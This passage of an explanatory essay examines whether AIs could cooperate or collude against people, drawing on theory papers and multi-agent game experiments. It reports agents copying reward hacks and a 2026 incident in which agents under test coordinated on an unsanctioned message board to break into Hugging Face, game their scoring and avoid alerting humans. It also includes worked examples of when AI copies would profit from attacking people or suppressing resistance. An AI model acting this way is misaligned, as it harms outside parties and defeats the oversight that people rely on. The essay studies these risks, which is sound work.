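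His conditions also create a problem for plans to keep the peace through trade. AIs that trade with people need to communicate, deal with the same partners repeatedly and see who keeps their promises. The same conditions make it easier for AIs to collude, because an AI that can build a reputation among human customers can also build one among other AIs.

### When skill at cooperating does harm

Dafoe and colleagues want AIs to become better at cooperating, but they also discuss how this could do harm. The most direct harm is to those outside the cooperating group. Online reputation systems help criminals trust each other, which harms their victims, and greater unity within one country can threaten its rivals.

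Collusion can also undermine competition that benefits everyone else. Companies cooperate when they fix prices, and so do students when they share answers in an exam. Markets and exams are useful partly because rivalry rewards effort and reveals information that participants would prefer to hide. People who use one AI to check another rely on the same kind of rivalry.

Cooperation often also depends on coercion. A contract holds partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it. Twenty AIs that agreed to divide the world would need some way to punish a member that made a separate deal with people. The better they were at punishing such deals, the less people could achieve by offering one of them better terms.

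Competition between groups is also one of the main ways agents learn to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues suggest it may be a good way to teach AIs to cooperate, but warn that cooperation may be hard to teach without also teaching coercion. AIs that learned to work together by beating other teams might learn to treat outsiders as opponents.

Dafoe and colleagues still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits the participants by definition, while harm to others is a side effect that may not occur. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when nuclear powers deter each other. Historically, large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small groups that lived at others' expense.

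These arguments are reasonable if everyone acquires the skills. They are much less reassuring if AIs learn to make binding agreements with each other and people do not. The AIs' threats and people's threats would then no longer cancel out, and the large, successful group could consist entirely of AIs.

AIs may also cooperate badly. Hammond and colleagues think it is far from guaranteed that more advanced AIs will reach more cooperative outcomes, and note that these AIs could make conflicts faster and larger. They compare them to adults, who may be able to stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own. People might not be safe if AIs fought each other, because the fighting could destroy power stations and farmland that people need.

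### Exclusion without a plot

AIs could also leave people out without ever agreeing to do so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes how companies might hand over more and more work to AIs to keep up with their competitors. As the AIs increasingly dealt with each other, business would move too fast for people to follow, which would give companies a reason to hand over even more. Once AIs think hundreds of times faster than people, consulting people would only slow them down. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AIs would then have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas.

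For an AI that thought 500 times faster than a person, waiting one minute for an answer would be like a person waiting more than eight hours. But an AI can do other things while it waits, just as a shop can stay open while its next delivery crosses the ocean. People, unlike gorillas, can also negotiate. These two points help only if people offer the AI something worth waiting for.

Hendrycks argues that competition between groups would favour groups made up only of AIs. A company of AIs and people would outperform an all-AI company only if the people added something. If they did not, mixed companies would lose customers and disappear, even if no AI wished people any harm. Hendrycks also expects AIs to develop reciprocity among themselves, while people, with little to offer in return, would be "left out in the cold".

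### A rule that protects only AIs

Assadi's reply to this kind of argument is that AIs that robbed people would have to fear being robbed next. *The case for AI property rights* compares people to Alaskans, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take that wealth, and would easily win the resulting war. Assadi thinks the same fear is the main thing that stops them. *Against Coercion* similarly predicts that AIs will value a legal order partly because it would protect them from each other.

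Assadi concedes that the argument fails if AIs have no difficulty coordinating, because property rights exist to solve coordination problems. But he doubts that they will coordinate that well, because neural networks are opaque and AIs would have reasons to hide how strong they were. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one side might secretly build a weakness into it.

A large difference in skill would not necessarily lead AIs to rob people either. Amazon is much better at organising things than someone who sells ice cream on a beach, but it does not seize the ice cream. Assadi thinks the danger is greatest when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one and the two share no legal system, as when British colonists destroyed Aboriginal society in Tasmania. If AIs joined the economy gradually, particular AIs might ally with particular people instead of all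 AIs allying with one another. He warns that denying AIs any rights would give them a shared reason to oppose people.

This is a good case against assuming perfect coordination, but AIs could take people's property without it. A rule that protects AIs and excludes people is simple, and every AI can tell that the rule protects it. Alaska is a poor comparison, because a state that helped rob Alaska would have no obvious reason to think itself safe.

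The fear of becoming obsolete would restrain an AI only if it cared what happened after it was replaced and expected newer AIs to treat old ones as it had treated people.

### Copies that share a goal

Copies of one AI would find it easier to work together than AIs with different goals would. Salib and Goldstein, who propose giving AIs contract and property rights, acknowledge that these rights might no longer give AIs a reason to keep the peace if they could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein oppose letting AIs copy themselves freely.

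In the inequality for trading or seizing, pV − C > T, copies of an AI that act together could raise p, the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that what people have is worth 100 to the AI (V), it would lose 20 by attacking (C), and trade between its copies and people is worth 40 (T). One copy attacking alone would have a 10% chance of success, so the attack would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. That is less than the 40 from trade, so the copies keep trading. A thousand copies attacking together would have a 70% chance, so the attack would be worth 70 − 20 = 50. That is more than trade is worth, so they attack.

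Copies could also replace people as trading partners. If they did for each other half the work they had been buying from people, trade with people would be worth only 20. An attack would then be worthwhile if its chance of success exceeded 40%.

Unpopular rulers often survive because each of their opponents waits for others to take the risk. Copies of an AI that share a goal would not have this problem.

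But identical copies also have identical weaknesses, which could give them a reason to stay on good terms with people. Lo and Zhao model competition between AI "lineages", whose copies share technology and can therefore fail together. After such a failure, people may restore the copies that have helped them. Natural selection can then favour lineages in which some copies help people, even though helping uses resources that could have gone into making more copies.

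A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal year, each copy that works only for itself leaves three copies, and each copy that helps people leaves two. One year in ten, a failure wipes out the whole lineage, and people restore one copy for every copy that helped them. If a fraction f of the copies help people, the lineage multiplies by 3 − f in a normal year and by f in a year with a failure. Its average growth factor per year in the long run is

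(3 − f)^0.9 × f^0.1

The most successful lineages are those in which 30% of the copies help people (f = 0.3), although no AI cares about people or plans to cooperate with them. A lineage that never helps people grows faster at first, but the first failure ends it.

Now suppose that other AIs also restore one copy for every three that the lineage had, whether or not those copies helped people. The last factor becomes (f + 1/3)^0.1 and growth is highest when f is zero, so helping people no longer gives the lineage any advantage.

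Lo and Zhao reach the same conclusion about AIs that learn to restore themselves. Above a certain level of self-sufficiency, selection favours AIs that give people no help, however accurately people reward help. The same is true if people are too bad at telling which copies helped them. A benefit that people pass on to every lineage alike has no effect, because lineages that didn't help receive it too.

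People may also stop rewarding helpful AIs. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Even if selection favours AIs that give people some help, people may not get enough to survive.

In the model, AIs that cannot restore themselves do not drive people to extinction, because they decline along with the people who maintain them. They would depend on people in this way even if human labour were neither cheap nor skilled. But the model leaves out AIs that plan ahead, which might behave well only until they no longer needed anyone to restore them.

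### Which premise matters most?

The premise about shared interests is the easiest to satisfy, since nearly any two AIs would prefer dividing the world to losing it. That shared interest can also help people. If one of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences cared about people and received an equal share in the bargain, people would benefit from 5% of the world's resources. The AIs would have a reason to include people that did not depend on people's bargaining power. This requires at least one AI that cares about people and is strong enough for the others to want it in the deal.

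The ability of AIs to verify each other's promises matters most when no single AI could defeat people but several together could. Without it, they might remain at peace with people because each feared that the others would betray it. But being able to verify promises does not give AIs a reason to exclude a useful partner, and AIs that trust each other completely could still benefit from trading with people they trust less.

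Yudkowsky also concludes too quickly that people could not take part in agreements with AIs. People make deals every day with companies whose inner workings they do not understand, relying on courts and on paying only at delivery. But they could not check whether an AI would keep a promise to treat them well once they had lost the power to enforce it.

The argument therefore depends most on whether AIs can do without people. In the three-party example, humanity cannot get more than it adds to the total the two AIs could secure alone. If it adds 120, even AIs that trust each other perfectly have a reason to offer it something, but if it adds nothing, they have no such reason. An AI strong enough to act alone would not need allies to take what people have.

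Cooperation between AIs can make people dispensable. For example, an AI that designs computer chips but has no factories needs people to make the chips, while one that runs factories but cannot design chips needs people for the designs. This dependence gives both AIs a reason to keep the peace with people, but they lose that reason once they can work with each other.

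## How do today's AI agents behave when they can cooperate?

Researchers can't yet test how superintelligent AIs would treat people or one another, but they can study today's AI agents. These are programs that let a language model carry out a task over many steps, often with tools. Most experiments test whether agents can sustain cooperation that benefits everyone in the game. Other experiments, and a serious incident in July 2026, involved agents that worked together at someone else's expense.

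### Repeated games with one partner

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports an early set of experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played many two-player games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, a strategy known as grim trigger. It also failed to take turns with a partner in a game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

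Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions gave the number of rounds. The models performed about as well as one another at coordination and strategic reasoning, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. The table shows three different patterns.

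| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 plays almost like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates more than half the time through round nine, then always defects in round ten, when its partner can no longer punish it. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates with anyone. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round of the game.

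People usually cooperate in only 10% to 20% of last rounds, so Claude's 57% is unusual. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that it may just not apply the reasoning about last rounds. If people had nothing left to offer an AI, one that valued cooperation in itself might still treat them well, but one that had only overlooked that reasoning might stop once it realised this.

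These percentages are only roughly comparable. The cheaper models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while the nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies and only once in each pairing. A model that retaliates will cooperate less when more of its opponents defect, so its percentage depends partly on which opponents it faced.

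In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled the opponents more tightly. Each model played 20 rounds against a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. The researchers told the model about the partner's reputation beforehand and showed it a picture of the partner's facial expression after each round. Older models, such as GPT-4o, took the partner's behaviour, reputation and expression into account. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), which can reason at length before they answer, relied mainly on behaviour and reputation.

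The newer models also cooperated almost always in a control game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. The older models were less consistent, which suggests that some of their earlier choices came from misunderstanding the game. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models again ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) finds that a longer memory can make AI models cooperate less. In theory, memory should help cooperation, because a player who remembers a defection can punish it. But in a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of choices when it had a history of one round and in only 25% when it had a history of 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time, however much history they had.

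In Affonso's experiments, however, the same Llama model cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner had defected. A model's rate of cooperation in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in another, even when the games are nearly the same.

### Sharing a lake

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, a group of agents shares a resource that grows back, such as fish in a lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish and the game lasts up to 12 rounds. In each round, all the agents decide at the same time how much to take. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5.

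Five agents sharing a lake with 100 units of fish can each take 10 every round, because the remaining 50 will double to 100. Over 12 rounds, each agent gets 120. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more. A single agent can also empty the lake by taking 60 while the other four take 10 each, but it then gets only half of the 120 it could have had. Even a selfish agent should therefore want the fish to last, provided it expects the others to hold back too.

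Most of the models in the original study emptied the lake, and even the best one sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of its runs. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most of the failures happened because the agents could not think through the long-term effects of taking too much. Those agents lacked part of the ability to cooperate, whether or not they were disposed to do so.

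*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the agents govern themselves. Five agents fish in a lake, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent that takes too much, move fish from one agent to another, or expel an agent. In the harder versions, the lake can only just support all five agents, or cannot support them all through fishing alone.

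The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted them down. This may have been a failure of cooperation, though a group that refuses to expel one member to save four is not obviously worse than a group that agrees to. In other cases, agents sacrificed their peers or themselves while expressing ethical concerns about it. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to make such sacrifices.

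### Do better reasoners cooperate less?

Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models that reason before they answer are often more selfish than those that don't. They used a four-player public goods game like the one Fehr and Gächter ran with students, except that the common pot doubles, so a contributor gets back half of what it puts in.

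The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round games.

| Developer | Model without explicit reasoning | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 96% | o1, 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3, 23% | R1, 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 93% |

Reasoning also reduced cooperation within a single model. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through five or six steps before deciding, its rate of cooperation fell by about 60%.

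In a single round, a player who cares only about its own points should keep them, so the reasoning models may have understood the game better. Their behaviour was more clearly a failure when the same group played ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less as the game went on, and the group earned less overall.

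Even this result has an innocent explanation. Li and Shirado told the models only that "future interactions are uncertain", to avoid end-of-game effects and prompts that would remind the models of published research. An agent that does not know whether it will meet its partners again has less reason to earn their goodwill.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed any reason for AI agents to be selfish. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other agents. Sending information was free, and the sender kept it too. The researchers told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue. The obvious policy was to ask for any information needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was complete.

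Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as agents that followed this policy perfectly, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, but OpenAI's more capable o3 completed only 17%. General capability did not predict performance across the eight models, although eight is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

To find out why some models did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With every request answered automatically, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it knew how to do the work. It reached 15% when the requests were automated and the agents only had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information, and the weaker models often described withholding it as a deliberate choice in their private reasoning.

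That conclusion is less secure for o3-mini, which fell from 50% to 17% when the system made its requests. In the ordinary game it had answered 95% of the requests it received, so it may have been willing to help but struggled with the number of automatic requests. A small bonus for sharing made models that withheld information much more cooperative.

More capable models do not consistently cooperate more or less than weaker ones. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate of Google's cheaper models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheapest ones about 40%.

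Affonso finds that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, generation or ability to reason. If that is right, a model's inclination to cooperate depends largely on how its developer trains it. A company that replaced its negotiating agent with a newer version could get a much less cooperative one without warning.

### Points are not a goal

A model that plays the prisoner's dilemma earns points it cannot use, and it usually keeps no memory of the game afterwards. Its training data also covers such games extensively, so some of its apparent cooperation may be habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites research in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. An agent that contributes under those conditions is not calculating what it will gain.

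Many experiments also group a model with copies of itself, which may make cooperation look easier than it would be in a mixed population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites a study in which cooperation sustained by repeated play weakened when the players differed.

These games can still show whether a model detects defection, retaliates, forgives, or exploits a partner who has no chance to respond. They provide much weaker evidence about whether a misaligned AI would keep a bargain with people over many years. None of the games lets a player take everything the others have and never need them again, which is the option that matters most in theories of trade between people and AI. An AI with a long-term goal might also cooperate in a ten-round test so that people would trust it later.

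### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs can learn to collude against customers. In their simulation, two competing companies each left pricing to a program that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

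The programs nevertheless learned to charge more than they would under normal competition. On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 1 is the profit if the companies acted as a single monopoly, their profits averaged about 0.85. To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Each program had learned to punish a price cut and then go back to high prices, much like a successful strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

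*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as an example of systems that do exactly what their designers asked and still make things worse, because the designers treated a game with several players as a single-player problem. Each company wanted only a profitable program. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simulated market that barely changed to learn their strategies, and real companies could not afford to experiment for that long.

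Language models need less practice. In 2024 the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. They told each agent to maximise its company's long-term profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. Their written plans included avoiding price wars.

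Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions considerably changed the prices they set. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival sells more units. A company could therefore encourage collusion unintentionally, and a regulator who read its instructions might find nothing wrong with them.

High prices alone do not prove that sellers are cooperating. Two copies of one model might independently choose the same price, or one seller might copy a price that seemed to work for the other. Customers pay too much in every case, but the remedies differ. Using different models could help if the copies are choosing the same price independently, but it would not stop sellers that punish each other's price cuts. The forced price cut in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues helps distinguish these cases because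 it shows that each program's price depended on what the other did.

### Cheating by example

Agents can also spread harmful behaviour without trying to help each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They could pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, but their instructions explicitly forbade this. The honest choices were to submit correct code anyway or to report the faulty test.

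When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's previous work. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying the cheat was not cooperation, because the teammate gained nothing when another agent copied it and no agent had to agree to anything. Vaid considers whether the agents instead took the accepted cheat as permission, because it showed what the team would tolerate, or simply learned from it a method that worked.

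There is evidence that agents copy a cheat both because it seems to be permitted and because they have seen an example. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, which suggests that permission matters. Even without a teammate's example, 44% of agents cheated after reading a sentence that said the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. But 34% cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Agents also copied a cheat 86% of the time when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so much of the effect does not depend on having a teammate.

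Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat.

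Cheating on one problem could carry over to the next. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a different problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Honest agents could do a lot to stop cheating from spreading if they warned others early. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

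About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and five of the six frontier models came from OpenAI. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against drawing strong conclusions from this ranking, because another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

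### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and private reasoning. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

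OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a particular program through a particular flaw. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other. Within days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

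The agents apparently hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve, and did not wish to harm Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
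| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but it did establish that the whole effort rested on a mistaken belief. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they didn't submit them because they thought the scoring system would also check how they had found them.

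### A division of labour

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One took charge of several large projects and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents took the lead during the attack and gave the rest "lanes" to work in.

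The agents also developed rules about who owned a task and how to pause or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. The rules did not always work. One agent asked for objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and then went ahead.

Some agents took risks that could help the group but not themselves. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, and sent the results to the board. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressured those that hesitated. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." METR saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and found only a few explicit trades.

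The theory of repeated games cannot explain such sacrifices, because an agent whose run had ended could not be repaid. Many agents volunteered partly because they believed they had already failed and so had little to lose. Training may also have played a part. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR did not investigate this, but if it is true, developers may have taught the agents a useful habit without teaching them when not to use it.

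### Allies, imitators or copies?

The assignments, handovers and sacrifices are strong evidence of deliberate cooperation, but some of the coordination may have happened because the agents were so alike. About 95% of them were instances of a single unreleased OpenAI model. They often understood messages that seem too short to make sense, perhaps because they were so similar and had similar tasks. At least two agents appear to have independently thought of personal mailboxes within hours of each other.

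The agents also imitated one another. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that this was outside their task, including one that continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

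A few of the many agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset from a hacked account. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried. Some saw no obvious way to do it, and others thought it was not their job.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 1%, or the agents tended to make the same choice. Both possibilities are a problem for plans that rely on one AI to expose a plot by many others. The agents also met most of the conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion easier, since they were similar, shared an aim and could communicate freely.

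METR's account has important limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the assistants had also misled it deliberately.

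This incident shows that agents can set up a large organisation that nobody asked for and direct it against an outside party, but a single incident can't show how often this will happen. The circumstances were also unusual, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skills with many impossible tasks and long running times, and some safety filters were switched off for the test. METR was not asked to find out whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

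None of these agents needed a long-term goal to cooperate. Each was trying to pass one test. Even so, the agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of others. A joint project can therefore outlast the agents that began it. METR found little sign that the agents tried to hide from people, as opposed to automatic checks. An AI with a goal years away would have more reason to keep such an organisation secret.

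## Would an AI that cannot cooperate be safer?

An AI that could not make agreements could not join a cartel or recruit other AIs for an attack on people. But it could not trade with people either, so it would have less to lose by attacking them.

The AI in the earlier example values what people have at 100 and would lose 20 by attacking. If trade is worth 40 to it, it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it cannot trade, a chance above 20% is enough. But an AI without allies is less likely to win. The table combines these effects, using invented chances of winning.

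| Chance of winning alone | Chance with allies | AI that cannot cooperate | AI that can cooperate | Safer for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Does not attack | Trades | Neither attacks |
| 30% | 50% | Attacks, wins 30% of the time | Trades | The cooperative AI |
| 10% | 70% | Does not attack | Attacks, wins 70% of the time | The uncooperative AI |
| 30% | 70% | Attacks, wins 30% of the time | Attacks, wins 70% of the time | The uncooperative AI |
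| 95% | 99% | Attacks, wins 95% of the time | Attacks, wins 99% of the time | Hardly any difference |

### A dominant AI and an AI among many

The last row describes a dominant AI, one with no rivals strong enough to check it. Such an AI doesn't need allies, so its inability to find any does almost nothing to protect people. If it spares them, it does so for its own reasons, like the patient monopolist in Thompson's model, which leaves people enough to keep them working.

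An AI that cannot cooperate is in a much weaker position when it acts among many others, because they can refuse to deal with it or join forces against it. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how a market could stop a paperclip maximiser in this position. As the maximiser makes more paperclips, each additional one is worth less to it, while the damage to everyone else increases.

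The market would use a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each agent states how much each option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total wins. Any agent whose statement changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes the others. Suppose a new paperclip factory is worth 50 to the maximiser and would harm four neighbours by 15 each. Their combined loss is 60, so the mechanism blocks the factory. If the factory were worth 70 to the maximiser, it would go ahead and the maximiser would pay 60.

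The mechanism works without any goodwill from the maximiser, but the other agents have to cooperate to run it and enforce its decisions. A dominant AI could ignore those agents.

People can also be safer when AIs do not cooperate with each other. In Thompson's model, people can flee to a rival AI only if the AIs do not collude.

### Training for a world that does not react

Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of developing AI tends to produce systems that are bad at cooperating. They call this approach "solipsistic", after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Developers train a system on a fixed collection of text, adjust it with a fixed scoring model and test it on fixed benchmarks. None of these reacts to what the system does, so the system learns to treat other agents as patterns to predict and exploit.

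One example is set in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to give their users more tables to choose from. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people are unable to eat out, although every system has done what its designers wanted.

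Trivedi and colleagues define three terms to describe what goes wrong:

- **Endogenous non-stationarity** means that using a system changes how its environment behaves, or what the environment rewards, because other agents adapt to it.
- **The train-test-deploy gap** is the system's performance on historical data minus its performance in actual use.
- **The self-undermining property** means that a change which improves performance in training makes performance in actual use worse.

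A simplified version of the restaurant example shows how they are related. Suppose each phantom booking was worth 10 points in the historical data. Once the system is in use, restaurants react to each phantom booking by overbooking a little more, which lowers the value of every phantom booking the system makes by 1 point. With x phantom bookings, the system scores 10x in training but only x(10 − x) in use.

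| Phantom bookings | Score in training | Score in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Up to five bookings, the system does better in use as its training score rises. Beyond five, each improvement in training makes it do worse in use, because it loses more value on its existing bookings than it gains from a new one. Trivedi and colleagues prove a general version of this. It holds when other agents respond in the way that is best for them, their responses change smoothly, and the patterns the system exploits depend on the others not changing their behaviour. The responses must also hurt the system by more than it gains directly from exploiting the pattern.

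Hammond and colleagues describe a similar case in financial markets, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

The argument does not show that an AI trained in this way will break its agreements. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements and avoids bad ones. A reservation system could honour every contract it signed and still contribute to a bad outcome for that society. Some of today's language models also cooperate in repeated games, despite largely solipsistic training. Trivedi and colleagues answer that good behaviour towards fixed human feedback may not last once other agents learn to exploit it, and that a capable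 model may only pretend to cooperate during evaluation. These concerns are a good reason to test AIs with partners that adapt, but they don't establish how often such training will fail.

### When nobody can push back

The proof assumes that other agents can respond, but a sufficiently powerful AI could prevent them from doing so. If the restaurants could not overbook, ten phantom bookings would be worth 100 points in use as well as in training. The system can score at most 25 while the restaurants are free to respond, so it would gain 75 points by stopping them. The same reactions that give a weak AI a reason to hold back may therefore give a strong one a reason to take control.

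Trivedi and colleagues consider an AI that can predict how everyone will respond. They reply that its release would create situations with no precedent, that people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and that there are too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. They add that even perfect prediction would not make the AI's decisions legitimate, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they consider illegitimate. These replies work against an AI that has to live with other people's choices, but a dominant AI that can prevent resistance does not need to predict it.

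People may also adapt in ways that make an AI stronger. In another of their examples, radiologists who rely on a diagnostic AI lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They confirm its suggestions, and it learns from the confirmations. Its diagnoses may become less accurate, but if its only objective is agreement with doctors, its score would rise. The fourth condition then fails, because the doctors' response helps the AI instead of hurting it.

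### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AIs can fail. Better cooperative skill affects them differently.

| Failure | Definition | Effect of better cooperative skill |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Reduces it |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some and worse for none | Usually reduces it |
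| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Can increase it |

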